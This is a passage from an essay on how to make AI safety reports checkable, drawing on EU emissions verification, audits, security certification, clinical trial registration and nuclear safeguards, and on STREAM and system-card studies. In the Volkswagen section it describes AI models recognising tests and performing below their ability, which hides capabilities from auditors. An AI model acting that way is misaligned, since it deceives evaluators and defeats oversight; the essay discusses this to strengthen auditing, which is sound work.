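| 2 | ±5% | ±13,500 tonnes |
| 3 | ±2.5% | ±6,700 tonnes |
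| 4 | ±1.5% | ±4,000 tonnes |

### How a verifier checks the plant

The operator writes a monitoring plan that describes the meters, calculations and tiers it will use, and a public authority must approve the plan. An accredited verifier, independent of both the operator and the authority, then checks each year's report.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) governs this check and always requires reasonable assurance. The verifier first identifies where errors are likely and plans its tests accordingly. It traces data from the original meter readings to the final report, recalculates figures and compares them with outside records where these exist. It also visits the plant to inspect the measuring equipment, interview staff and look for sources of emissions missing from the report. If a sample turns up an error, the verifier investigates the cause and decides whether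 to test more. Before the verifier issues its report, a reviewer who did none of this work checks the whole process.

The materiality level is 5% of reported emissions for categories A and B and 2% for category C. For the example plant, 5% is about 13,500 tonnes. A plant twice as large would emit 538,560 tonnes and fall into category C, so its allowed error would be smaller, at about 10,800 tonnes.

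An omission counts as a misstatement, but meter uncertainty within the permitted tier does not. Suppose the example plant's report leaves out a backup boiler that burned 3,000 tonnes of diesel. Based on the standard values for diesel, the boiler's emissions were about 9,600 tonnes of CO2, or 3.5% of the reported total. This is below the 5% materiality level, but the operator must still correct the error once the verifier reports it. If the operator refuses, the verifier may treat the error as material because of its nature or circumstances. The verifier must also add errors together. If the report had also missed a week of gas readings, which would have added about 5,200 tonnes, the total error would exceed 5%.

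The verifier can't declare a report satisfactory if it contains uncorrected material misstatements. It can also conclude that it had too little evidence to give an opinion. If the operator breaks the monitoring rules, the verifier must report this, even when the authority approved the monitoring plan.

Much of this would work for AI. A regulator could approve the 200 tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring rules before the developer tests Model M, whereas the American laws let developers choose their own methods. The rules could also require higher tiers of measurement for more capable models.

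The EU's treatment of uncertainty may be the most useful part. If carbon dioxide leaks from an underground store and the operator can't measure the leak to within ±7.5%, it must add the excess uncertainty to the reported amount. An operator with an uncertainty of ±20%, for example, must report 12.5% more than it measured, so it gains nothing from measuring badly.

Model M's score would look poor by these standards. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of cyberattack tasks in general, its score of 15.5% has a 95% confidence interval of about 10.5% to 20.5%. The margin on either side is roughly a third of the score, and the upper end is above the threshold. The developer would need about 3,700 tasks to reduce the margin to ±7.5% of the score.

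### The IPCC's tiers are different

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also defines three tiers of methods for estimating national emissions. In Tier 1, a government multiplies national activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by a default emission factor. Tier 2 uses factors specific to the country or technology. Tier 3 uses detailed models or measurements from individual plants.

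The IPCC's tiers rank methods by sophistication and set no maximum uncertainty. The EU's tiers for the amount of fuel do limit uncertainty. Its tiers for emission factors resemble the IPCC's and range from standard values, mostly from the IPCC, to laboratory analysis.

Tiers of method would be easier to introduce for AI, because a rule could define them without anyone knowing each method's error. It could put a standard benchmark in Tier 1, tests with specialised tools in Tier 2 and months of work by human experts in Tier 3.

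But a more elaborate method isn't necessarily accurate. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) estimated emissions from field measurements and found them about 60% higher than the official US inventory reported. The researchers thought the inventory's methods probably missed emissions released under abnormal operating conditions. Standard tests of an AI model could similarly miss rare behaviour.

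### What disclosure changed, and where checking failed

There is good evidence that mandatory disclosure can change what companies do. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) studied a US rule that made listed mine owners include their safety records, which were already public elsewhere, in their financial reports. Safety citations at their mines fell by about 11%, injuries by 13% and labour productivity by about 0.9%, relative to mines whose owners weren't subject to the rule.

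Carbon reporting had a similar effect. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) examined a 2013 rule that made listed British companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions in annual reports. These companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to a control group of other European companies, with no significant change in gross margins.

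Companies also found ways around the rules. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied a US programme that publishes emissions from plants above 25,000 tonnes a year. Power plants in the programme reduced their emission rates by 7%, but companies that owned both reporting and non-reporting plants shifted some emissions to the non-reporting ones. An AI developer could similarly move risky work to a model just below a reporting threshold.

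These studies measure the effect of publishing information, and none isolates the effect of an outside check. Events in the carbon market suggest why checked figures matter. When the first verified emissions data came out in spring 2006, traders learned that governments had issued more allowances than plants needed to cover their emissions, and the price of an allowance fell by about half within weeks.

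Auditors can also miss very large errors. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years but failed to test the most basic assertion, that the reported assets exist. Wirecard said EY had received spurious confirmations of the bank balances. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found that auditors chosen and paid by the plants they inspected systematically under-reported pollution.

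Regulators have since paid more attention to evidence that reaches the auditor through the company. WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025) describes a US rule that requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of outside information that the company gives them in electronic form. The rule applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. For Model M, such information might include an external tester's report or a cloud provider's computing records. The auditor should be able to get these directly from whoever produced them.

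### Putting AI into company reports

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, wants companies to cover AI in their existing financial and sustainability reports. Its draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (July 2026) adds an "AI dimension" to these reports without creating a new standard. None of the main sustainability standards reviewed in the draft has a topic devoted to AI. The draft covers how a company governs AI, how AI affects its strategy, how it manages risks and impacts, and what metrics and targets it uses.

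The mine-safety study suggests that this could help even if the information is already public. A company's board and investors read its annual report, but many will never open a system card. The draft also suggests that companies disclose whether the board signs off on the results of AI risk assessments and audits.

However, the recommendations concern the company as a whole, so an individual model's score might never appear. They also rely on existing definitions of materiality. Financial materiality covers information that matters to investors and lenders, while impact materiality covers effects on people, society and the environment. A developer that applied only the financial definition could leave out a serious danger to the public if it didn't expect that danger to affect its finances. Partnership on AI rates financial filings as a primary source for investors but of limited use to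 safety researchers, for whom system cards are a primary source.

### Danger has no agreed unit

The main objection to using company accounts and emissions reports as a model for AI safety reporting is that money and emissions are measured in agreed units, while dangerous capability is not. For example, a score of 20% on one developer's cyberattack tasks may mean something completely different from 20% on another's. Partnership on AI acknowledges that many AI-related risks and impacts don't suit numeric measurement.

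Agreed units are partly conventions, though. The EU rules count a tonne of nitrous oxide as 265 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An earlier IPCC assessment used 298, and the figure depends on the choice to compare warming over 100 years. The convention works because everyone uses the same number. AI developers could also agree on a common set of tasks, but they would have to keep replacing the tasks as models improved or the answers leaked into training data.

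Auditors also check many figures that nobody can measure directly, such as a bank's expected loan losses. An auditor can examine the bank's method, data and assumptions, make an independent estimate, or look at what happened after year-end. All three would work for Model M. The auditor could check whether the developer gave the model suitable tools and enough attempts, run its own tests, and later find out whether users got the model to do more than the developer had reported.

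I think this reply succeeds for claims about ability but not for claims about harm.

A bank learns within a few years how many of its loans went bad, so an auditor can check whether its past estimates were too optimistic. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes to show how much danger a score of 20% indicates.

Forest carbon credits show that an agreed unit is not enough to make claims reliable. Each credit stands for a tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere by preventing deforestation, so its value depends on the baseline, an estimate of how much forest would have disappeared without the project. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) compared 26 project sites in six countries with similar areas elsewhere. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and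 the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. Outside auditors check such projects against the certification programme's rules, but the rules allowed unrealistic baselines.

Who writes the criteria therefore matters as much as who does the audit. In accounting and emissions trading, a separate body writes them. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's preferred approach. This would stop a developer from choosing an easy test, but two auditors could then give Model M different tests and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

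## What do security certificates, clinical trials and nuclear safeguards add?

Governments that certify secure technology have met the same problem, because two laboratories can check similar products against different requirements. These governments first graded how thoroughly a laboratory examines a product, and later began to standardize the requirements it checks. Clinical trials and nuclear safeguards deal with problems that company accounts only touch on. In clinical trials, researchers may choose their measure after seeing the results, and under nuclear safeguards, governments may never declare the most important material.

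### Seven levels of security checking

The Common Criteria are an international standard for checking the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A developer writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it faces, the conditions it assumes and the security functions it provides. The developer also chooses one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), which determines how deeply a licensed laboratory checks the product against the security target. A government body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

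Each level in the current version, Common Criteria (2022), builds on the one below.

| Level | What the evaluation adds | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The laboratory tests the finished product against its documentation | Basic, using publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | The developer supplies design information and test results; the laboratory repeats some of the tests and looks for new weaknesses | Basic |
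| EAL3 | Tests cover the security functions more fully; controls guard against tampering during development | Basic |
| EAL4 | The laboratory examines a more detailed design and part of the source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | The developer describes the design in a partly formal notation and structures the code so that others can analyse it | Moderate |
| EAL6 | The developer supplies a mathematical model of selected security rules and a simple, layered design | High |
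| EAL7 | The developer describes the high-level design formally; the laboratory repeats all the developer's tests | High |

Higher levels provide more confidence but cost more. A laboratory can complete an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help. EAL4 is the highest level that is likely to be affordable for an existing product line, and EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow function. A developer may add requirements to a level but may not claim the level without meeting all of its requirements. AI reporting could copy that rule, because a claim such as "top level, except for the outside tests" would mislead most readers.

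The upper levels require resistance to more capable attackers, but only for the functions and conditions in the security target, so a high level doesn't mean that a product is secure in general. For example, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002. The requirements came from a profile written for organisations with well-managed, non-hostile users, so the certificate gave little assurance about attacks from the internet. Ten months later the Blaster worm spread to Windows 2000 computers around the world.

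### From levels to product profiles

High-level evaluations were also slow and expensive, and buyers struggled to compare the results. The US government therefore moved towards protection profiles. A profile sets the threats and security functions for one type of product, such as firewalls, and can also specify the tests. In 2014 the countries that accept each other's certificates lowered the limit for acceptance from EAL4 to EAL2, except for evaluations that followed a profile they had developed together.

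The 2022 version of the standard formalises this approach. If a product claims "exact conformance" to a profile, the evaluation may not go beyond the profile's scope, and the developer can't add requirements to an EAL. The laboratory loses some freedom to investigate its suspicions, but buyers can compare the products. iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 15408-5* (2026), a catalogue entry for a recent edition, still lists all seven levels, and European governments have continued to use the higher ones for smart cards.

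A profile could specify the tasks, number of attempts and tools used to support a claim like the invented one about Model M. It would need frequent updates, like any shared set of tasks.

The upper EALs would be much harder to copy because they depend on a design that an evaluator can trace from a written requirement down to the code. A developer could provide this for the software around Model M, such as its access controls, but nobody designed the model's billions of weights one by one. An auditor with all the weights still could not tell what the model can do by reading them.

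### One date or a whole period

A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product. Companies that run online services change their systems constantly, so their customers often ask for a SOC 2 report instead. In it, an accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, but the company designs its own controls to meet them.

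SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report covers whether, as of a single date, the company has described its controls fairly and whether those controls would meet the criteria if they worked. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period, usually three to twelve months.

Suppose Model M's developer has a rule that two managers must approve anyone's access to the model's weights. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the auditor would confirm that the rule existed on that day and made sense. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor might also pick 25 occasions when someone gained access and check for both approvals. If staff had ignored the rule 10% of the time, the Type 1 auditor might never notice, while the Type 2 auditor would have about a 7% chance (0.9^25) of finding both approvals in all 25 cases.

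OpenAI and Anthropic already obtain Type 2 reports, which cover how they protect data, not whether their models are dangerous. The same method would work for other routines, such as a rule that every new model goes through a cyberattack test before release, although it would not improve the test itself. A six-month audit period may include several models, so the auditor would need to sample from each.

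### Registering a clinical trial before the results

In a clinical trial, researchers usually compare treated patients with others on many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and days in hospital. If a drug has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can therefore make a useless drug look effective.

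To prevent this, researchers are supposed to work in a fixed order:

1. Before the first patient enrols, they enter the trial in a public register that records the date. The entry names the primary outcome, on which the trial will mainly stand or fall, and the secondary ones.
2. They write a protocol and a plan for the statistical analysis.
3. They run the trial and record any changes to the plan, with reasons.
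4. They report every outcome they registered, and identify any they added later.

Leading medical journals began to require trial registration in 2005. According to *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review that combined earlier studies, the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

Many researchers registered their trials late or vaguely. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) checked 559 published trials against the registers. Researchers had registered 16.5% of the trials only after they ended, and another 13.2% without a clear primary outcome. Of the 389 trials registered in time with a clear outcome, researchers had changed at least one primary outcome in a third by publication.

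That proportion has been fairly stable. A 2015 review, *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, found a median of 31% across earlier studies. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found 27% among 285 trials in journals on digestive and liver diseases. The most common discrepancy in the 2024 study was a different time of measurement, which can be harmless.

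Registration may still have changed what trials find. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration became standard in these trials at about the same time, but ordinary care also improved over those decades, which left less room for a new drug to help.

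Other researchers never post their results. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that only 36% of the completed trials in the US register that began in 2007 had posted results there. But the register shows that the trials without posted results took place. Without it, outsiders would have no list of trials to compare with the published reports.

### How much did the checklist help?

Journals also use a checklist called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), first published in 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest version, which has 30 items, including the register entry, where to find the protocol, the exact definition of each outcome, and any important changes after the trial began.

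A journal can endorse the CONSORT checklist without enforcing it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials published over six weeks in 2015 by five leading medical journals that endorsed CONSORT. It compared each article with the trial's earlier protocol or register entry and counted any openly declared change as correct. The articles still correctly reported only 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without identifying them as new.

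Goldacre and colleagues then wrote to the journals about the 58 trials with discrepancies. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, and the *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. The researchers didn't assess whether the discrepancies changed any trial's conclusion, so their figures don't measure how often readers were misled.

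The evidence that the CONSORT checklist improves reporting is mixed. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which journals that endorsed the checklist had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items. But journals that were already careful may be more likely to endorse it.

Two experiments found no clear benefit from reminding peer reviewers which reporting items to check. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) emailed the reviewers of randomly chosen submitted articles a list of ten important items. The published articles in that group adequately reported 69.3% of the items, compared with 66.6% in the control group, a difference small enough to be chance. A parallel experiment with trial protocols found almost no difference.

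By contrast, in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a specialist checked eight items in each article and asked the authors for whatever was missing. These articles averaged 7.0 complete items, compared with 5.7 after normal review. The work took about 87 minutes per article. The experiment was small, with 24 articles at one journal, and the researchers had to estimate final scores for six that the journal rejected.

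Researchers have written similar checklists for AI evaluations, but these experiments suggest that a regulator would achieve little by circulating one unless someone also compares each report with the list and sends back the incomplete ones. At 87 minutes per report, or even ten times that, the cost of checking would be trivial for a frontier developer.

A confidential register would also help with Model M, because the developer would have to explain any later change to the tasks, the scoring rule or the 20% cutoff.

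However, an AI test is much easier to run in secret than a clinical trial. A drug company can't complete a five-year trial with thousands of patients and then register it as new without many people noticing. Model M's developer could run 200 tasks overnight, adjust the rules until the score looked good and register the test the next morning, so the auditor would also need records of earlier runs. But an auditor can repeat an AI test in days, which is rarely possible with a large trial.

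### A plutonium balance

Nuclear inspectors have more experience with undeclared activity than almost anyone. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all their peaceful nuclear material. IAEA (2022), the agency's glossary of safeguards terms, explains how the checks work.

Each plant operator divides the site into areas, measures the material that enters and leaves each one, and periodically measures everything inside. The state sends these figures to the agency. Inspectors compare them with the plant's records, count and weigh items, and take samples for analysis. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras.

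The agency plans this work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency also estimates how long someone would need to turn each material into bomb components: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Material that can be converted faster therefore needs more frequent checks.

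The main calculation is "material unaccounted for" (MUF), the difference between the amount of material the records imply and the amount the operator finds. The following example covers one year at a hypothetical plant that makes plutonium fuel.

| Plutonium | Amount |
|---|---|
| Measured at the start of the year | 200 kg |
| Received during the year | + 600 kg |
| Shipped during the year | − 557 kg |
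| Amount the records imply | 243 kg |
| Measured at the end of the year | 240 kg |
| Material unaccounted for | 3 kg |

A 3 kg gap can arise without theft, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to pipes and filters. For this type of plant, the agency expects a measurement uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 0.5%. That is 3 kg of the 600 kg received, so the gap is ordinary.

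But this uncertainty can also hide a theft. Suppose measurement errors follow a bell curve and inspectors investigate only apparent losses above three standard deviations, or 9 kg. If someone stole 8 kg, enough for a bomb, the apparent loss would exceed 9 kg only about 37% of the time. With a limit of two standard deviations, or 6 kg, inspectors would catch the theft about 75% of the time, but they would also get more false alarms. A plant with no theft would exceed the lower limit about once every 44 years, instead of once every 740.

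Theft is harder to detect at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel, the expected uncertainty of 1% would give its annual balance a standard deviation of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. That balance could not reliably detect the theft of 8 kg, one significant quantity, so inspectors need more frequent balances as well as the seals and cameras.

### Checking for false and missing declarations

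A thief could also leave the stolen plutonium in the records. The balance would then look normal, and inspectors would discover the theft only by measuring the containers. Suppose the 240 kg at the invented plant is in 120 cans of 2 kg each, and a thief has emptied four. The glossary gives a formula for how many cans to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of cans, D is the number that a thief would have to empty and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. With β at 5%, the inspectors must measure 120 × (1 − 0.05^(1/4)), or 64 cans. The thief could instead take 67 g from every can. Inspectors could then discover the theft by measuring any one can, but only with an instrument precise enough to detect a 3% loss.

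The formula also works for test records. In the earlier Model M example, which had nine wrongly marked attempts, it gives a sample size of 48, one more than the exact calculation gives.

These methods check whether a declaration is correct, but a correct declaration may still be incomplete. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. The agency began to strengthen its methods in 1993, and in 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a model for an extra agreement with each state.

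States with this agreement must also report on uranium mines, related research and exports of specialised equipment, and give inspectors wider access. The agency checks one state's reported shipments against another's receipts. It also identifies each route a state could take to obtain bomb material and looks for signs of it. Inspectors wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, because particles a thousandth of a millimetre across can reveal undeclared work.

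The wording of the agency's conclusions depends on this access. For 2021, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 72 countries, according to Hiroshima for Peace. For another 60 countries with an Additional Protocol, and 45 without one, it concluded this only for declared material. Its conclusions for India, Israel and Pakistan are narrower still, covering only the items under safeguards, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

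AI auditors could easily adopt this practice. An audit report should make clear whether the auditor concluded that "the developer reported its declared tests correctly" or that "we looked for undeclared tests and models and found none", because the first conclusion is much weaker.

The accounting method transfers only in part. Computing power can be counted somewhat as plutonium is, since chips are physical objects and each can do only so much work in an hour, but a model's abilities can't be counted this way. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the plant 8 kg short, whereas copying Model M's weights leaves the developer's inventory unchanged. A model can also become better at cyberattacks because a user gives it a new tool, even if the model itself stays the same. And nobody has set a threshold for hacking skill equivalent to the "significant quantity" used for nuclear material.

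### The car that recognised the test

Even correct and complete records can mislead if the product behaves differently during the test. Regulators used to measure car emissions mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that recognised this test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time. The software let the emission controls work fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

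The laboratory results were accurate, so a better audit of them would not have exposed the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled some cars, then admitted the truth in September 2015 after US regulators refused to approve its new diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The EU began to require road tests for new car models in 2017.

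AI models can also recognise tests. Developers have reported that their models' written reasoning sometimes includes statements that they are probably being tested. A model may learn to recognise tests in training, without being deliberately programmed to do so as Volkswagen's cars were. If Model M performed below its ability on the 200 tasks, an auditor could confirm all 31 successes and still underestimate what it can do.

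Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. An auditor could, for instance, keep some tasks secret from the developer and make the test resemble ordinary use. An equivalent of a road test is more difficult, because investigators can safely measure a car's exhaust on any street but should not let a model attack real hospitals to measure its capabilities. Investigators could also search Volkswagen's software for the instructions that detected the test, but a model's weights contain no such readable instructions.

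An AI auditor does have the advantage of being able to run the same model thousands of times. The auditor could give Model M matching tasks, some that look like tests and some that look like real work, and compare the scores. A large difference would be a serious warning, but similar scores would be less informative because the model might have recognised both kinds of task as tests.

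## How much technical detail does a checkable AI report need?

An auditor can rerun an AI test in days, but only with a description of how the developer ran it, which published results rarely include. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It counts each model's score on one measure of one benchmark as an entry, and 96.5% of entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

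### What published results leave out

For an ordinary benchmark, the list of basic settings had only two items: the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of entries and the length limit from 95.6%. Both can change a score. For example, a model that reaches the length limit halfway through a calculation gets the question wrong even if its work was correct up to that point.

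For agentic tests, in which a model works through a task in many steps, the list also included the testing software, the test plan and the limits on each run. Every entry for an agentic test lacked both the plan and the limits. The invented test of Model M's cyberattack ability would be an agentic test.

Developers documented their tests even less than outsiders did. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark on which both had reported results, outsiders filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields and developers filled in none.

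Only one party, often an outside tester, had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs, so readers usually had no second score to compare. Only the developer had reported a result for about 15% of the pairs for agentic benchmarks and less than 1% for safety benchmarks. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these gaps may be due to chance or to different settings, but readers can't tell which unless the settings are reported.

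Reuel and colleagues took their data from testing software, public leaderboards and volunteers, not from system cards. A developer may also have published a missing setting elsewhere.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used companies' own documents to score 13 of them on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The average score was about 41. Twelve companies published tests of what their model could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts others would need to repeat those tests. No company adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with its training data, so a high test score could partly reflect memorised answers.

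The companies disclosed less about risks. Four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM published a risk test that outsiders could repeat. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good ability scores help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report did fall, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre that runs the Index. The Index covers models that were current in May 2025, so some companies may have improved since.

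Academic researchers leave out similar details. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test. Of those on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% specified whether reasoning was turned on.

### The STREAM standard

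STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist for system cards, with 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers benchmarks of abilities that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it to cyberattacks would be fairly simple.

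| Group | Criteria | What the system card should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test is about, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, how the scoring works, and who or what grades the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and how testers tried to bring out the model's full ability |
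| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would disprove it, expected progress, time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

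At most 23 criteria apply to any single test, because some are alternatives. For example, three apply only if people grade the answers, and three others only if a model does.

A card can satisfy a criterion (1 point), partially satisfy it (0.5) or not satisfy it (0). Partial credit requires meeting a stated minimum, and full credit has further requirements. For example, one criterion covers which scores would rule a danger in or out. For partial credit, the developer must explain whether the result could be strong evidence either way. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges, justify them and disclose whether it chose them before the test.

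McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer registers in advance that a model scoring below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence of such skill, so the developer would test further.

Only information in the system card itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for details in a separate research paper. This saves readers from assembling the evidence themselves. The total score is less helpful because every item is worth the same. A card loses one point for omitting the exact model version, the same as for omitting a forecast of future performance, although the first omission is much worse for an auditor.

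STREAM also has a rule for details that could help an attacker. The developer may leave them out of the public card without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and the card includes a relevant statement from that body. The developer may also black out parts of a sample question. In one of STREAM's examples, a question about modifying a pathogen hides the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but still shows what kind of answer the test requires and how hard the question is compared with the others.

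The value of such a statement depends on its wording. A reader learns much less from "we received the 200 tasks" than from "we read the 200 tasks and they match the developer's description".

### Three system cards from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to grade the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards for their unusual detail, so the results show some of the better reporting of early 2025. Because the companies had published the cards before STREAM existed, the results don't show how companies respond to the standard.

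At least one card met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of them fully. No card met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, fully describing the elicitation and stating what result would disprove the conclusion.

Individual tests did worse than this combined total. The best-documented test in the o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Claude card and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini card. The companies could have improved their cards a lot by copying each other. For example, all three cards included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to solve problems in laboratory experiments, but only the Gemini card gave confidence intervals and only the other two gave human scores.

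Human scores can change how a result looks. Google's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the same six tests, the model was ahead of the experts on three and roughly level on the others. (The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison flatters the model.)

The virology test also shows that a scoring format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI's card reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used multiple-choice questions with one correct answer each. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have had a ceiling that kept a better model from scoring higher.

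SecureBio's recommended format came out after the o3 card, so OpenAI could not have followed it. The card named the format it used but didn't explain how that choice might affect the result.

There seems to be no newer version of STREAM, and no one seems to have used it to grade system cards again. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more recent, but it grades companies on safety as a whole. It ranks Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI runs a broader set of tests and works with a range of outside testers. These grades don't show whether a reader could repeat any particular test.

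SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 shows that much fuller reporting is possible. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of the model in April 2026. For the virology test, it states which version it used, the number of questions (322), the number of runs (at least 10), the number of refusals (none) and that the biological content filter was off. The model scored 52.0% ± 0.3%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test.

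Even here, a reader could misunderstand the "± 0.3%". It probably describes how much the score varied between runs of the same questions. If the 322 questions are a sample of all the virology problems SecureBio could have asked, the 95% margin could be as large as 5.5 percentage points. A report should therefore specify what its margin of error covers.

### Listing the claims and their scope

STREAM covers one test at a time, but a system card may contain dozens of claims, and it is often unclear which test supports which claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose a claim inventory, which would list every safety claim in a report with its scope, the evidence needed to check it, who may see that evidence, and any uncertainty.

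The inventory includes a scope statement with four parts:

- which version of the model the testers used, and whether it was the released one
- whether the test took place offline, in live use or in a protected copy of the live system
- which other components were present, such as tools, monitoring or human review
- what remains uncertain, for instance how often the grader makes mistakes

Vishwarupe and colleagues designed this for conference papers, but developers could use it in system cards too. Their example is an invented model that supposedly stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 questions about weapons. The scope statement shows that this claim is weaker than it sounds, because the testers put each question to the model directly, without giving it tools for working through a task in steps. They also didn't measure the grader's error rate or check whether the model recognised the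 test.

Another claim in the same example is that a training method "reduces" the share of harmful requests the model refuses from 71% to 94%. The intended word was presumably "increases". A reader can spot the mistake only because the figures are next to the claim.

According to McCaslin and colleagues, Audit Cards, a 2025 proposal, report the computing resources and data available to evaluators and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. These circumstances affect what an evaluator can find. For example, SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for only eight days, and it acknowledges in its report that it did not systematically check whether users could get around the model's safeguards.

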